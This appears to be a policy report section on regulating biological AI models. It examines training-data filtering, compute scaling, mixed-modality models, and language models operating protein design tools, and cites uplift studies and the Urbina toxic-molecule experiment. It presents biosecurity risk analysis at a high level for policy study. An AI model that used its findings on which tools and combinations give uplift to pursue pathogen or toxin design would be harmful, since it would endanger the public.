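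The original Evo is even harder to interpret. It was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA from prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) and the viruses that infect bacteria. On Arc Institute's *Evo* page, its developers describe it as competitive with specialised models at predicting function in prokaryotes. The training data lacked animals and plants as well as the excluded viruses, so any weakness on human viruses could come from either gap. NVIDIA, which helped to build Evo 2, describes the first model as suited to "limited cross-species tasks" and the second to broad ones. Evo 2's developers added eukaryotic genomes, but they also used about 30 times as much data and built a larger version with a new design, so the improvement cannot be credited to the added organisms alone.

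### Filtered language models

Developers can also filter text, and two studies from August 2025 found that this works in much the same way. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models without it. On a test of harmful capabilities, the part of the score above chance fell by 33%, while the models kept their useful abilities. If guessing would score 25%, for example, a fall from 34% to 31% would count as a reduction of one third.

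For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at the University of Oxford, the AI Security Institute and the non-profit EleutherAI removed text on biology that people could misuse from training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models knew little about the removed topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Compared with models given safeguards only after training, they were also more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach them this material.

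The University of Oxford (2025) quotes Stephen Casper of the AI Security Institute, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, as saying that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The study's abstract is more cautious, reporting that the filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it if it appeared in the material they were given. Filtering had removed facts but left the general ability to read and reason, which the models had learned from the rest of their training data.

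As with protein models, filtering training data seems to have more effect on larger language models. Maiwald and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found this, one of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and the other of models with up to 5 billion.

### The kind of data and its content

These experiments all compare one protein model with another, or one language model with another, and find that leaving certain content out of the training data weakens the model in that area. None compares a protein model with a language model on the same dangerous task, so they do not show that protein data as such are more dangerous than text.

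The lower American threshold for biological models depended on the second claim. Officials had to assume that a given amount of compute creates more danger when a developer uses it to train on biological sequences rather than words. The filtering results are equally compatible with that assumption and its opposite. A fair test would need a measure of danger that applies to both kinds of model, such as how much each raises a trained biologist's chance of completing the same harmless stand-in task.

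"Biological sequence data" is also a very broad category, since viruses supplied only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB when Epoch AI reported the share in early 2024. The share may have changed since then, but 2% of the roughly 203 million entries that UniProt (2026) counted in January 2026 would be about 4 million, which is close to the number of viral sequences that Hayes et al. put on their list for ESM3-open.

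The viral share was lower in the Institute's training set, at 0.88%, and only about one sequence in 900 came from a virus family that infects humans. The set contains one representative for each cluster of similar proteins, so a heavily studied virus with thousands of nearly identical entries counts for less. Hayes et al. also listed 147,000 non-viral sequences from organisms on the American pathogen and toxin list.

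A supporter of the broad category could reply that a small share of viral data is enough. Protein models usually learn from large public collections, which include viral sequences unless a developer removes them. "Trained on biological sequences" is therefore a reasonable proxy for "trained on viruses" for large general protein models, but a poor one for models trained only on antibodies, plant proteins or industrial enzymes.

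The same fact is also a problem for any trigger that depends on what a model is "primarily" trained on. The training data for the Institute's filtered and unfiltered models differed by less than 1% of the sequences. A law that applied only to models trained mostly on pathogen data would miss every model in the study, including those that had learned most about viruses. A trigger based on content would have to specify particular data, perhaps with a minimum quantity, regardless of their share of the training set.

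A trigger based on training data would also give developers an easy way to avoid its duties. Filtering did little harm to performance on other proteins, so a company designing enzymes could leave out the specified viruses and lose almost nothing. A vaccine developer could not do the same, because it needs a model that works well on viruses. Under a trigger based on modality, the enzyme company would face the same duties whether it filtered or not.

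### From one organism to another

All living things share ancestors, so a model might learn something about viruses from non-viral proteins. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) explains why this matters for proposals to restrict data on dangerous viruses. If dangerous abilities come from pathogen data, restricting some viral datasets could reduce risk and leave most research unaffected. But the restrictions may achieve little if a model can acquire the same abilities from data on distantly related organisms.

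The Institute's study found that little of what the models learned carried over between virus families. When the researchers removed only some families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter models, performance fell mainly on those families and hardly changed on the ones they had kept. Performance seemed to fall on a few kept families, but most of these had too few test sequences for reliable estimates. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controls like the Biosecurity Data Levels might therefore affect only the families they cover. That would be good for other research, but the controls would do nothing about a dangerous family that officials had failed to list.

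Models seem to transfer more of what they learn between closely related proteins. The broadest filter removed viral proteins and about 1.9 million similar proteins from other organisms. In the largest model, removing these similar proteins raised the loss on viral proteins by another 0.086 nats, half as much again as removing the viral proteins alone. The model had evidently learned something about viruses from the similar proteins.

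Data on older viruses can also be enough for a model to make some useful predictions about a new, related one. Aharony cites a model trained only on sequences from before 2020 that predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in one part of the COVID-19 virus.

The effect of filtering out viral data also depends on the task. In the Institute's two largest models, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable than to predictions of whether it still functions. The small loss in ESM3-open's structure predictions fits this pattern. The physics of folding is the same in every organism, so a model can learn much of it from human or bacterial proteins. A viral protein's function in its host is more specific to the virus. If knowledge of function matters more for causing harm, restricting viral data would help more than an average over all tasks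 suggests, but nobody has shown that this knowledge matters more.

*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of ESM-family models instead of removing data. These representations place proteins roughly along a line, with familiar proteins from cells at one end, random strings of amino acids at the other, and viral proteins in between. The line is shorter in larger models, but the amount of shortening differs between virus families. A single figure for how well protein models handle viruses could therefore hide large differences between families, and so could a rule that treated all viruses alike.

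An experiment could settle much of this question. Researchers would choose a harmless test group, such as a family of viruses that infect bacteria, and train a series of models with the same design and compute. The first model would train on all the data, the second on everything except the test group, and the third on everything except the test group and its close relatives. Later models would also exclude more and more distant relatives. If performance on the test group collapsed as soon as the group's own data was removed, the ability would depend on that data, and controls on narrow sets of data could work. If performance fell only after the distant relatives were removed too, such controls would achieve little.

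The Institute's four filters are a partial version of this experiment. A fuller version would train several models on each dataset, to separate real effects from chance, and would include DNA models and other designs. It would also need larger models, because an ability that hardly carries over between virus families at 650 million parameters might carry over at 100 billion. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used about 100 times as much compute as the largest model in the Institute's study.

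## Does training compute track capability in biological models?

The case for a lower compute threshold for biology also rests on the assumption that biological models become more capable with more training compute, which is only partly true. More compute usually makes a protein or DNA model better at predicting sequences, but performance on other tasks improves unevenly and sometimes declines. Some small models also have abilities that much larger ones lack.

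### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data and its training compute. OpenAI proposed and tested such laws while developing its GPT language models, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025). For compute, the simplest form is

loss = k × C^(−α)

where the loss is the model's error in predicting its data, C is the training compute, k is a constant and α determines how fast the error falls. With an α of 0.04, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 9%, and lowering it by another 9% takes ten times as much again. Developers can fit the curve to small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one.

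Regulators care about what a model can do, and that does not always improve as the loss falls. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, cite an analysis of 46 language tasks in which only 39% scaled predictably. Performance on the rest rose and fell, got worse or followed no trend. Compute is therefore a rough guide to capability even for language models, and using it for biological models raises further problems.

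Biological models face a shortage of varied data. The protein database UniRef is published in several versions, some of which merge similar sequences into one entry. Spinner and colleagues found that the unmerged version has grown fastest, so new entries increasingly resemble old ones. Data on protein structures are much scarcer than sequence data. In early 2024, Epoch AI counted about 213,000 experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, which was growing by only 6.5% a year. Epoch AI's 2026 survey of biological models concluded that data seemed to limit progress more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

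*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) argues that the sequence around a missing piece of DNA gives too little information for a model to predict that piece confidently, and that models trained on this task disagree with one another. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) cites research in which genomic models that started from random parameters sometimes matched or beat pretrained ones on practical tasks, so the compute used for pretraining gave no advantage in those cases.

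### AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion

To argue against the 10^23 threshold, Rivera compares the structure predictor AlphaFold 3, which took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train, with the protein design model RFdiffusion, which took 2.14 × 10^20:

(1.38 × 10^23) ÷ (2.14 × 10^20) ≈ 640

The threshold would catch AlphaFold 3 and miss RFdiffusion, potentially the more hazardous of the two, by a factor of about 470.

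Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A single Nvidia A100 processor at its full rated speed could perform 2.14 × 10^20 operations in about eight days. A threshold low enough to cover RFdiffusion would therefore apply to almost any research group that could use one such processor for a month.

AlphaFold 3's place above the threshold is less certain, because its estimated training compute is only 1.4 times the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, even the estimates in its most confident category could be wrong by a factor of three. Large training runs also typically use only 30% to 50% of their processors' rated speed, so an estimate that assumed full speed would be two to three times too high. An overestimate of either size would put AlphaFold 3 below the threshold. Its developers also trained it on protein structures, whereas the 2023 order referred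 only to "sequence data". No plausible error in the estimates would move RFdiffusion above the threshold.

The comparison shows that a single compute figure cannot rank the hazard of models that do different jobs, as AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion do. Compute may still be useful within one type of model, and RFdiffusion might well have become better at design with more training. A government could set a separate compute threshold for each job, but it would first have to decide which jobs were hazardous, and that is much of the work of writing a capability trigger.

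### Small models on ProteinGym

ProteinGym allows a fairer comparison because it tests every model on the same task. This public benchmark includes the 217 laboratory experiments on mutations that the AI Security Institute used in its filtering study. As in that study, a model scores 1 if it ranks the mutations exactly as the laboratory did.

When Rivera checked the results, GEMME, a model with a few easily understood parameters, ranked tenth of 72 models, ahead of some much larger protein language models. The list has since grown, and Bioconductor (2026) distributes a data package that covers 79 models.

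*A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.556 for the system VenusREM2, which is 0.038 above the previous best on the official ranking. VenusREM2 combines six versions of an existing protein model and adjusts their scores using related proteins and predicted structures. Without the adjustment, the same six versions scored 0.031 lower, so most of the lead came from a step that requires no training compute.

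Tan and colleagues then applied the adjustment to 71 combinations of model and scoring method, and every one improved. The average gain was 0.068 on ProteinGym and 0.094 on a separate collection of experiments on viral proteins. A regulator who classified these models by training compute would have left them in the same class, even though their predictions about viral proteins had improved.

Models with far more compute do not necessarily perform better either. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes a test in which 13 general-purpose language models ranked protein variants in 276 tasks, most of them from ProteinGym. The best one beat most specialised models that use only the sequence but did not match the leading specialised predictor.

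ProteinGym is a limited guide to how dangerous a model is. Predicting whether a mutation damages a protein is useful for medicine and many kinds of design, but a high score does not mean that a model can produce a working organism or a new toxin.

### When larger versions do worse

Several developers have released the same protein model in different sizes, which removes some of the other differences between models. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, report that in three of these families, predictions about mutations got worse beyond a certain size:

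| Model family | Better at predicting mutation effects | Larger but worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

The 100-billion-parameter version of xTrimoPGLM is well above the American threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens would need only 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifth of that. A trigger at 10^23 would therefore cover the larger version and miss the smaller one, even though the smaller one did better at this task.

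Hou and colleagues traced the decline to the way biologists usually get these predictions, which is to compare the probability a model gives the mutated protein with the one it gives the natural protein. A very small model gives most amino acids about the same probability, so every mutation looks harmless. A very large model can give the natural amino acid a probability close to 1 at every position, so nearly every mutation looks harmful. Predictions were best between these extremes, when the model gave the natural amino acids an average probability of about 0.3.

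On PTEN, a human protein linked to cancer, the 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2 outscored both the smallest version (8 million parameters) and the largest (15 billion). It scored 0.55 against an experiment that measured the effect of PTEN mutations on cell growth and 0.46 against one that measured the protein's stability, while the other two scored below 0.3 on both.

This explanation weakens the result as an argument against using compute to track capability. If the largest models score badly because they are too certain, they may still have learned more about proteins than the standard score reflects. *From Likelihood to Fitness* supports this possibility with a method that averages a model's scores over sequences that have evolved under similar pressures. The method improved predictions across model families and sizes without retraining. A regulator should therefore not take a falling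 benchmark score as proof that the extra compute added no useful ability.

More data does not bring steady gains either. Spinner and colleagues tested 14 versions of AMPLIFY, a protein language model its developers had trained on yearly releases of UniRef from 2011 to 2024. The average ProteinGym score fluctuated, falling between the 2018 and 2021 releases even though the database grew, and the best version reached 0.38. Spinner and colleagues saw no sign that the models had learned all they could from such data, and performance on one well-studied bacterial enzyme, beta-lactamase, rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the period.

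Spinner and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on top of AMPLIFY, using measurements from one laboratory experiment on beta-lactamase. The simple model scored about 0.6 on later experiments, whichever version of AMPLIFY they used. The experiments covered nearly the same mutations, which made the task easier than predicting unfamiliar ones. Even so, one laboratory dataset and very little compute did about as well as a decade of additional sequences. This favours triggers based on particular sensitive data, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's condition on highly sensitive training data, over triggers based on compute.

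### Evidence that scale helps

Compute does improve some abilities. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* reports that the loss of protein models closely follows a power law, and that the models still seem undertrained even after more training than is optimal for a language model of the same size. Hou and colleagues accept that larger models are better at filling in hidden amino acids and modelling protein structure. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 on most benchmark tasks. A regulator worried about an ability that depends on structure would have more reason to watch compute than one worried about mutation effects.

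The broadest comparison of DNA models is *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026), which tested 40 models on 100 tasks. The correlation between a model's size and its average score was 0.573, where 1 would mean that a larger model always did better. Leaving out one model trained only on bacteria and similar organisms raised this to 0.694. Size is therefore a substantial guide to performance on these tasks.

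It is still an unreliable guide to any particular model. Ledneva and colleagues found 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, models with more than a billion parameters scored on average only 0.075 higher than those with fewer than 200 million. By contrast, two models of about 500 million parameters, built on different designs, were 0.131 apart. The link with size also varied by task:

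| Type of task | Correlation between model size and score |
|---|---|
| Chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA | 0.587 |
| Places where cells cut and rejoin RNA | 0.547 |
| Viruses, including those that infect bacteria | 0.439 |
| How accessible a stretch of DNA is to the cell | 0.240 |

The last of these correlations could be due to chance. GENEB measures how useful a model's internal summaries of DNA are for sorting sequences into categories, so a regulator cannot use it to judge how well larger models write new genomes. Parameter count is also only one factor in training compute.

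*dnaHNet* (2026) measures compute directly and finds that genomic models improve as it increases, with a scaling exponent (α) of 0.06 for a new design and 0.04 for an existing one, StripedHyena2. On a simple power law, ten times as much compute would lower the error by about 13% with the new design and 9% with the old. StripedHyena2 would need 3.75 times as much compute to match the new design. This supports the idea that compute matters, but it also makes a fixed threshold less reliable. A model with the new design could match the performance of a 10^23 FLOP model with the old design using about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which would put it below a threshold set at 10^23.

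### How fast compute has grown

Developers have certainly acted as though compute helps. The eight- to tenfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 was about as fast as for language models. A later analysis by Epoch AI looked at the four largest models of each type at any given time and measured the slowdown since then:

| Type of model | Growth since | Growth per year | Plausible range |
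|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and DNA language models | May 2021 | 3.7 times | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Specialised models, such as AlphaFold | May 2022 | 2.2 times | 1.1 to 7.4 |

Compute increases tenfold in about 13 months if it grows ninefold a year, in 21 months if it grows 3.7-fold, and in almost three years if it grows 2.2-fold. The ranges are wide because few models qualified, and the estimates depend on how many of the largest models are counted.

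Growth in compute shows how much developers were willing to spend, which is weak evidence about capability and even weaker evidence about danger. Diminishing returns could explain the slowdown, but so could a shortage of money or good data.

In early 2024, Epoch AI knew of one biological sequence model above 10^23 FLOP, xTrimoPGLM-100B. By published estimates, ESM3, ESMC 6B and, narrowly, AlphaFold 3 are now above it too. Evo 2 almost certainly is as well. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and one pass over roughly nine trillion letters of DNA gives

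6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That makes at least five biological models. The number is probably higher, because Epoch AI's 2026 survey found compute estimates for only a small subset of its models, and companies may have trained others without publishing anything about them. Five is still a manageable number for a regulator, but those five may not be the models most worth examining.

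### Unfamiliar cases

Most of these tests use proteins and DNA that biologists already know well, but someone designing a new biological agent would need a model that works on unfamiliar ones. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review of recent developments for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran (2026) reports that biological foundation models still do poorly on cases very different from their training data and at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Experts interviewed for the review described recent progress in protein design as steady refinement.

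Teran also found that purpose-built tools still outperformed large foundation models on specific tasks. In one comparison from November 2025, general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and finding mutations that change it, although further training might close the gap. RFdiffusion's successor, RFdiffusion3, came out as open-source software in December 2025. It does jobs that used to need several separate tools and runs about ten times faster than the earlier version.

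Current models' weakness on unfamiliar cases is reassuring, but it makes future models harder to predict. Average scores could rise for years without models getting much better at new designs, or that ability could improve quickly once someone produces the right data. Teran expects the largest change to come within two to five years, from systems that design molecules, test them in an automated laboratory and retrain on the results. Such a system could gain abilities through many small rounds of training, each far below any compute threshold.

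### A test of the compute threshold

To justify a particular threshold, researchers would have to measure how a capability of concern changes with compute. Aharony notes that little published work directly measures the security-relevant abilities of biological models, and that larger models in several classes do not consistently outperform smaller ones. Average benchmark scores cannot replace such measurements, because a dangerous ability could improve or stay flat regardless of what happens to the average.

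Researchers could test whether capability rises with compute by using a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. They would train the same model architecture on the same data at several levels of compute, use each version to generate the same kind of design, and record how many designs worked in the laboratory. Work with the Evo models already provides something like a single data point. Scientists made 285 virus genomes from the models' designs, and 16 worked, a success rate of about 6%. Nobody has published the same measurement for a series of models that differ only in compute.

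The researchers would then repeat the experiment with other model designs. If the success rate began to climb at about the same compute each time, officials would have good reason to set a threshold just below that point and to move it as training methods improved. If it began to climb at hundreds of times less compute for some designs than for others, any single threshold would either miss the most efficient models or cover nearly every laboratory that trains a biological model.

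## Can language models and scientific models still be told apart?

A separate threshold for biological models works only if officials can say which models are biological. When President Biden signed the 2023 executive order, this was usually easy, because most developers trained a model either on text or on biological sequences. It has become harder because some developers now train a single model on text, proteins and molecules, and some language models can operate protein design tools that other people built.

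### Training on mixed data

Epoch AI described the first difficulty in early 2024. The order's lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a language model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from every known protein sequence without triggering either threshold. The sequences would make up only about 14% of its training data. Epoch AI added that such a model might match or outperform the smaller, purely biological models that the order covered, and asked policymakers to consider how the rules should treat training across several fields.

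Galactica, a 2022 language model for science, had already been trained partly on protein and gene databases. Developers outside Meta had further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the company's LLaMA model on instructions about proteins, so that users could ask for protein designs in words. Epoch AI judged that neither model was primarily biological.

Newer models mix the data more thoroughly. For *BioMatrix*, Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 on another 304.4 billion tokens of text, proteins and small molecules. They converted everything into a single stream of tokens, so the model learns to predict an amino acid, a piece of a molecule's shape and part of an English word in the same way. A user can describe a molecule in words and get a structure, or supply a protein and get a description. Pei and colleagues report leading or competitive results on 77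 of 80 tasks.

The additional training for the larger version, which has 4 billion parameters, took roughly

6 × (4 × 10^9) × (3.044 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 14 times below the old biological threshold, though it leaves out the compute that went into Qwen3 itself.

According to *TheBioCollection* (2026), another mixed model, NatureLM, covers even more: small molecules, proteins, DNA, RNA and materials. A separate trigger for chemistry or materials would therefore run into the same problem. Scientific models can also take in language, as *MIMIC* (2026) shows with a model of proteins and nucleic acids that accepts ordinary-language descriptions of the cell or the experiment.

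The word "primarily" is especially hard to apply when training has several stages. For *Intern-S1* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a general model on 5 trillion more tokens, over half of them scientific. This stage took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, since only 28 billion of the model's 241 billion parameters act on each token. Whether the model is primarily scientific depends on whether officials count only that stage or also the earlier training. Even a primarily scientific model may not be trained primarily on "biological sequence data", which is a much narrower category.

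General models may also learn more from biological data than small specialised ones do. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a trillion-parameter general model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task, and the specialised one scored 2.57. On an enzyme function task, the scores were 72.70 and 19.79. The general model was also far larger, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language, which weakens the comparison. But the results still suggest that the share of biological data in a training set is a poor guide to how much biology a model has learned.

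A later model from the same laboratory makes it hard to say even what counts as one model. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a 397-billion-parameter general model to which developers can attach a small, separately trained biology module. Both read the same input, and each gives a probability for every possible next token. A third component then combines them:

final probability = (1 − λ) × general model's probability + λ × module's probability

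The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and changes from token to token, so the module has more influence when the subject is biology. Attaching it raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32 without changing the general model. A regulator would have to decide whether the module is a separate model, a modification of the general model, or part of a new, combined model.

Classifying models by their output instead of their training data, as European law does, would not avoid these problems. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that produces only protein sequences is probably not general-purpose. A large protein model built on a language model could fall within the rules because it can also write text, even if both models had the same abilities with proteins.

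### Language models that operate scientific tools

A language model that can run a program trained on protein data does not need to be trained on that data itself. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models use such programs. Its benchmark divides a protein design project into one planning task and eight practical ones, which include finding information, choosing software, running it and judging the results. The project concerns a viral protein, and Cai and colleagues withheld the details that someone could misuse.

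They gave 15 models ten attempts at each task. Seven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every time, which is evidence about their safeguards but not their abilities. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the other eight. Both got full marks on every attempt at four of the practical tasks, most of which involved finding information or choosing tools. They were much less reliable when they had to combine biological knowledge with tool use. The open-weight models were generally weaker, particularly on long tasks.

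Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get full marks at least once on all eight practical tasks. To estimate a model's chance of completing the whole project, Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying its success rates on the eight tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro, that gives

1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.027

or about 3%. This is a rough figure, since each rate comes from only ten attempts and an answer that falls short of full marks may still be useful.

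Cai and colleagues also gave three of the nine tasks to 11 specialists in protein design and related fields, who worked under time limits and without AI. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Type of task | Specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

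Specialists who had used such tools before averaged 0.94 on the second task, compared with 0.72 for the rest. A language model might therefore help biologists more if they have never used these tools.

The benchmark is easier than a real project because Cai and colleagues installed the tools in advance, tested each step separately and supplied correct answers from earlier steps where a task needed them. They also made none of the proteins in a laboratory, partly for safety, so the scores do not measure whether the designs would work. But the models they tested all date from 2025, and current ones can probably do more.

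Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested seven language models for *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. Most could operate the two tools in the study, including the protein model ESM3, but not consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working on their own, and giving them more biological information did not reliably help.

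Neither evaluation measured what a beginner gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants from outside science and engineering answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each, with or without language models.

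Access to language models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with language models scored higher than experts using only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. On one long virology task, access made no clear difference, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the most important paper.

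The experiment is good evidence that language models help novices with biology on a computer. It is weaker evidence about design tools, because most of the tasks involved answering questions rather than running programs. Cai and colleagues propose a more direct test as future work, in which novices, general researchers and specialists would attempt their tasks with and without a language model.

### One component or the whole combination

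The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* in July 2026. The brief warns that letting language models operate biological tools may create abilities that are not apparent when testers examine either one alone. The combination could let less skilled people use existing tools and help experts design something they could not have designed before. The brief relies on earlier research and interviews with specialists, so it gives a reason to test such combinations but does not prove that they are dangerous.

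A separate trigger for biological models can miss risks that arise when language models learn to operate them. A laboratory might release a protein model that only a few hundred specialists know how to use. If a language model could operate it a year later, many more people could use it, even though the protein model had not changed. The laboratory's original risk assessment would then be out of date, and the laboratory might not know. NTI's *The AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, have already opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers.

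Conversely, a rule for language models alone would ignore the program that makes the design, even though experienced specialists can run that program themselves. It would also depend heavily on language models' safeguards, which vary widely. Seven models refused everything in the ABLE tests, but in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants who used language models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

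Controls on hazardous data and DNA orders suffer less from this problem, because they do not depend on what kind of model someone uses.

Supporters of a separate trigger can reply that most biological models are still specialised programs. Most of the models in Epoch AI's 2024 collection were trained only on biological sequences. *TheBioCollection* lists separate families of models for proteins, genomes and single cells. The language models in the ABLE tests had to call on separate design tools. Officials could therefore correctly classify most biological models by their training data.

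The reply answers the problem of mixed data fairly well, at least for now. A definition can be useful even if it misclassifies a few models, although those few may include some of the largest. The reply does not answer the problem of combinations, because officials might easily tell a language model from a protein model and still miss a danger that appears only when someone uses them together.

### Three ways to change the trigger

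A rule could apply to every model trained on more than a certain quantity of biological sequences, whatever their share of the training data. Or it could count only the compute spent on those sequences. In Epoch AI's example, that compute would be 14% of 10^25 operations, or 1.4 × 10^24, which is 14 times the old biological threshold.

Either version would close the gap left by the word "primarily", but the data would be hard to count. Pei and colleagues inserted protein sequences into the text of scientific articles, right after each protein's name, so officials would have to separate sequence from prose within a single sentence. The count would also depend on how a model splits its data into tokens. BioMatrix uses one token for each amino acid, whereas the original Qwen3 groups several letters together, so the same protein would make up a smaller share of Qwen3's data. Counting amino acids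 instead of tokens would solve this. A low limit might still cover many general language models whose training data included a few biological databases, and a model trained on plant proteins would count as much as one trained on viruses.

**Judging the whole system.** Regulators could instead assess a language model together with its tools and the controls on who can use them. This approach most closely matches how the risk arises. It suits a company that offers a language model and biological tools in one online service, because the company can see which tools the model uses and restrict access to the riskiest. Cai and colleagues suggest controlled access instead of open release for systems that score highly on tests like theirs.

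The approach is much harder to apply when a user connects an open language model to an open protein model at home, because neither developer built the resulting system. The number of combinations is also a problem. Pairing each of the 1,100 or more biological tools that Lee and colleagues mention with the 15 language models in the ABLE tests would give at least 16,500 systems. The Frontier Model Forum would narrow the list by concentrating on tools that help with design, engineering or experimental planning and leaving out many that only classify or interpret data, but someone would still have to decide which tools to include.

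**Testing models with tools attached.** Under this option, each developer would remain responsible for its own model but would have to test it in combination with others. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. The model is a version of the language model GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences, available only to approved organisations. In one test, it received predictions from biological design tools for five similar proteins and had to identify the one that actually attached to its target. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 50% correct. In the other, the model competed against a free, specialised method at designing DNA sequences. The threshold was winning 80% of the time, and the model won far less often.

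Both tests measure what a language model adds to a specialised tool, which testing either one alone cannot do. But the results would soon go out of date, because a better tool might appear a month later. Regulators could choose a standard set of tools and require new tests whenever the set changed. A university laboratory that developed a protein model would need to test it with a leading language model attached, and the language model might refuse the task.

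Researchers could help lawmakers choose between these options for mixed data by training pairs of models of the same size on the same proteins, adding a large amount of text to the training of one model in each pair. If both did equally well on protein tasks, the share of biological data would not matter, and a rule should count the amount of biological data instead. If the added text made a model much worse at those tasks, the gap in the 2023 order would be less serious than it appears.

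To test combinations of models, researchers could give a harmless design task to four groups of people: one with only the internet, one with a language model, one with a design tool, and one with both. Suppose the success rates were 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%, respectively. Testing either component alone would miss most of the effect, and only the second or third option would detect it. If the rates were instead 5%, 10%, 35% and 40%, the design tool would account for nearly all of the improvement, which would favour a separate trigger for such tools. Researchers would need to run the experiment with both novices and trained biologists, since the language model may matter most to novices and the design tool to biologists.

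## Do chemistry, materials and weather models need triggers of their own?

A government that gives biological models their own trigger will have to decide whether to do the same for other sciences. A separate trigger is worthwhile only if a field meets three conditions. First, there must be a plausible way for its models to lead to severe harm, such as many deaths, or testers would not know what to look for. Second, the models must make that harm much easier to cause than it is with existing tools. If they don't make it easier, restricting them would not reduce the danger. Third, there must be no better point of control, such as the sale of a dangerous ingredient.

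Chemistry comes closest to meeting these conditions, because people have used chemical weapons repeatedly in recent years and researchers have shown that someone could misuse a drug-design model.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-design model

The best-known evidence is a commentary that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to design drugs, worked with a Swiss government laboratory and King's College London to examine how someone might misuse its model. According to Marc-Michael Blum in a compendium from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), the model generated about 40,000 molecules, most of them new, and predicted that some would be more toxic than a known nerve agent.

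Urbina and colleagues concluded that designing potentially toxic molecules on a computer takes little effort, time or computing power. They did not publish the molecules. They recommended restricting access to models that can design such molecules, considering a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities, and teaching more ethics to science students, especially those in computing.

Nobody made or tested the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, says the work showed how easily someone could redirect such a model and how many candidates it would then produce, but not that any particular candidate was toxic. Keeping the list secret was sensible, but Blum points out that it prevented other researchers from checking the predictions.

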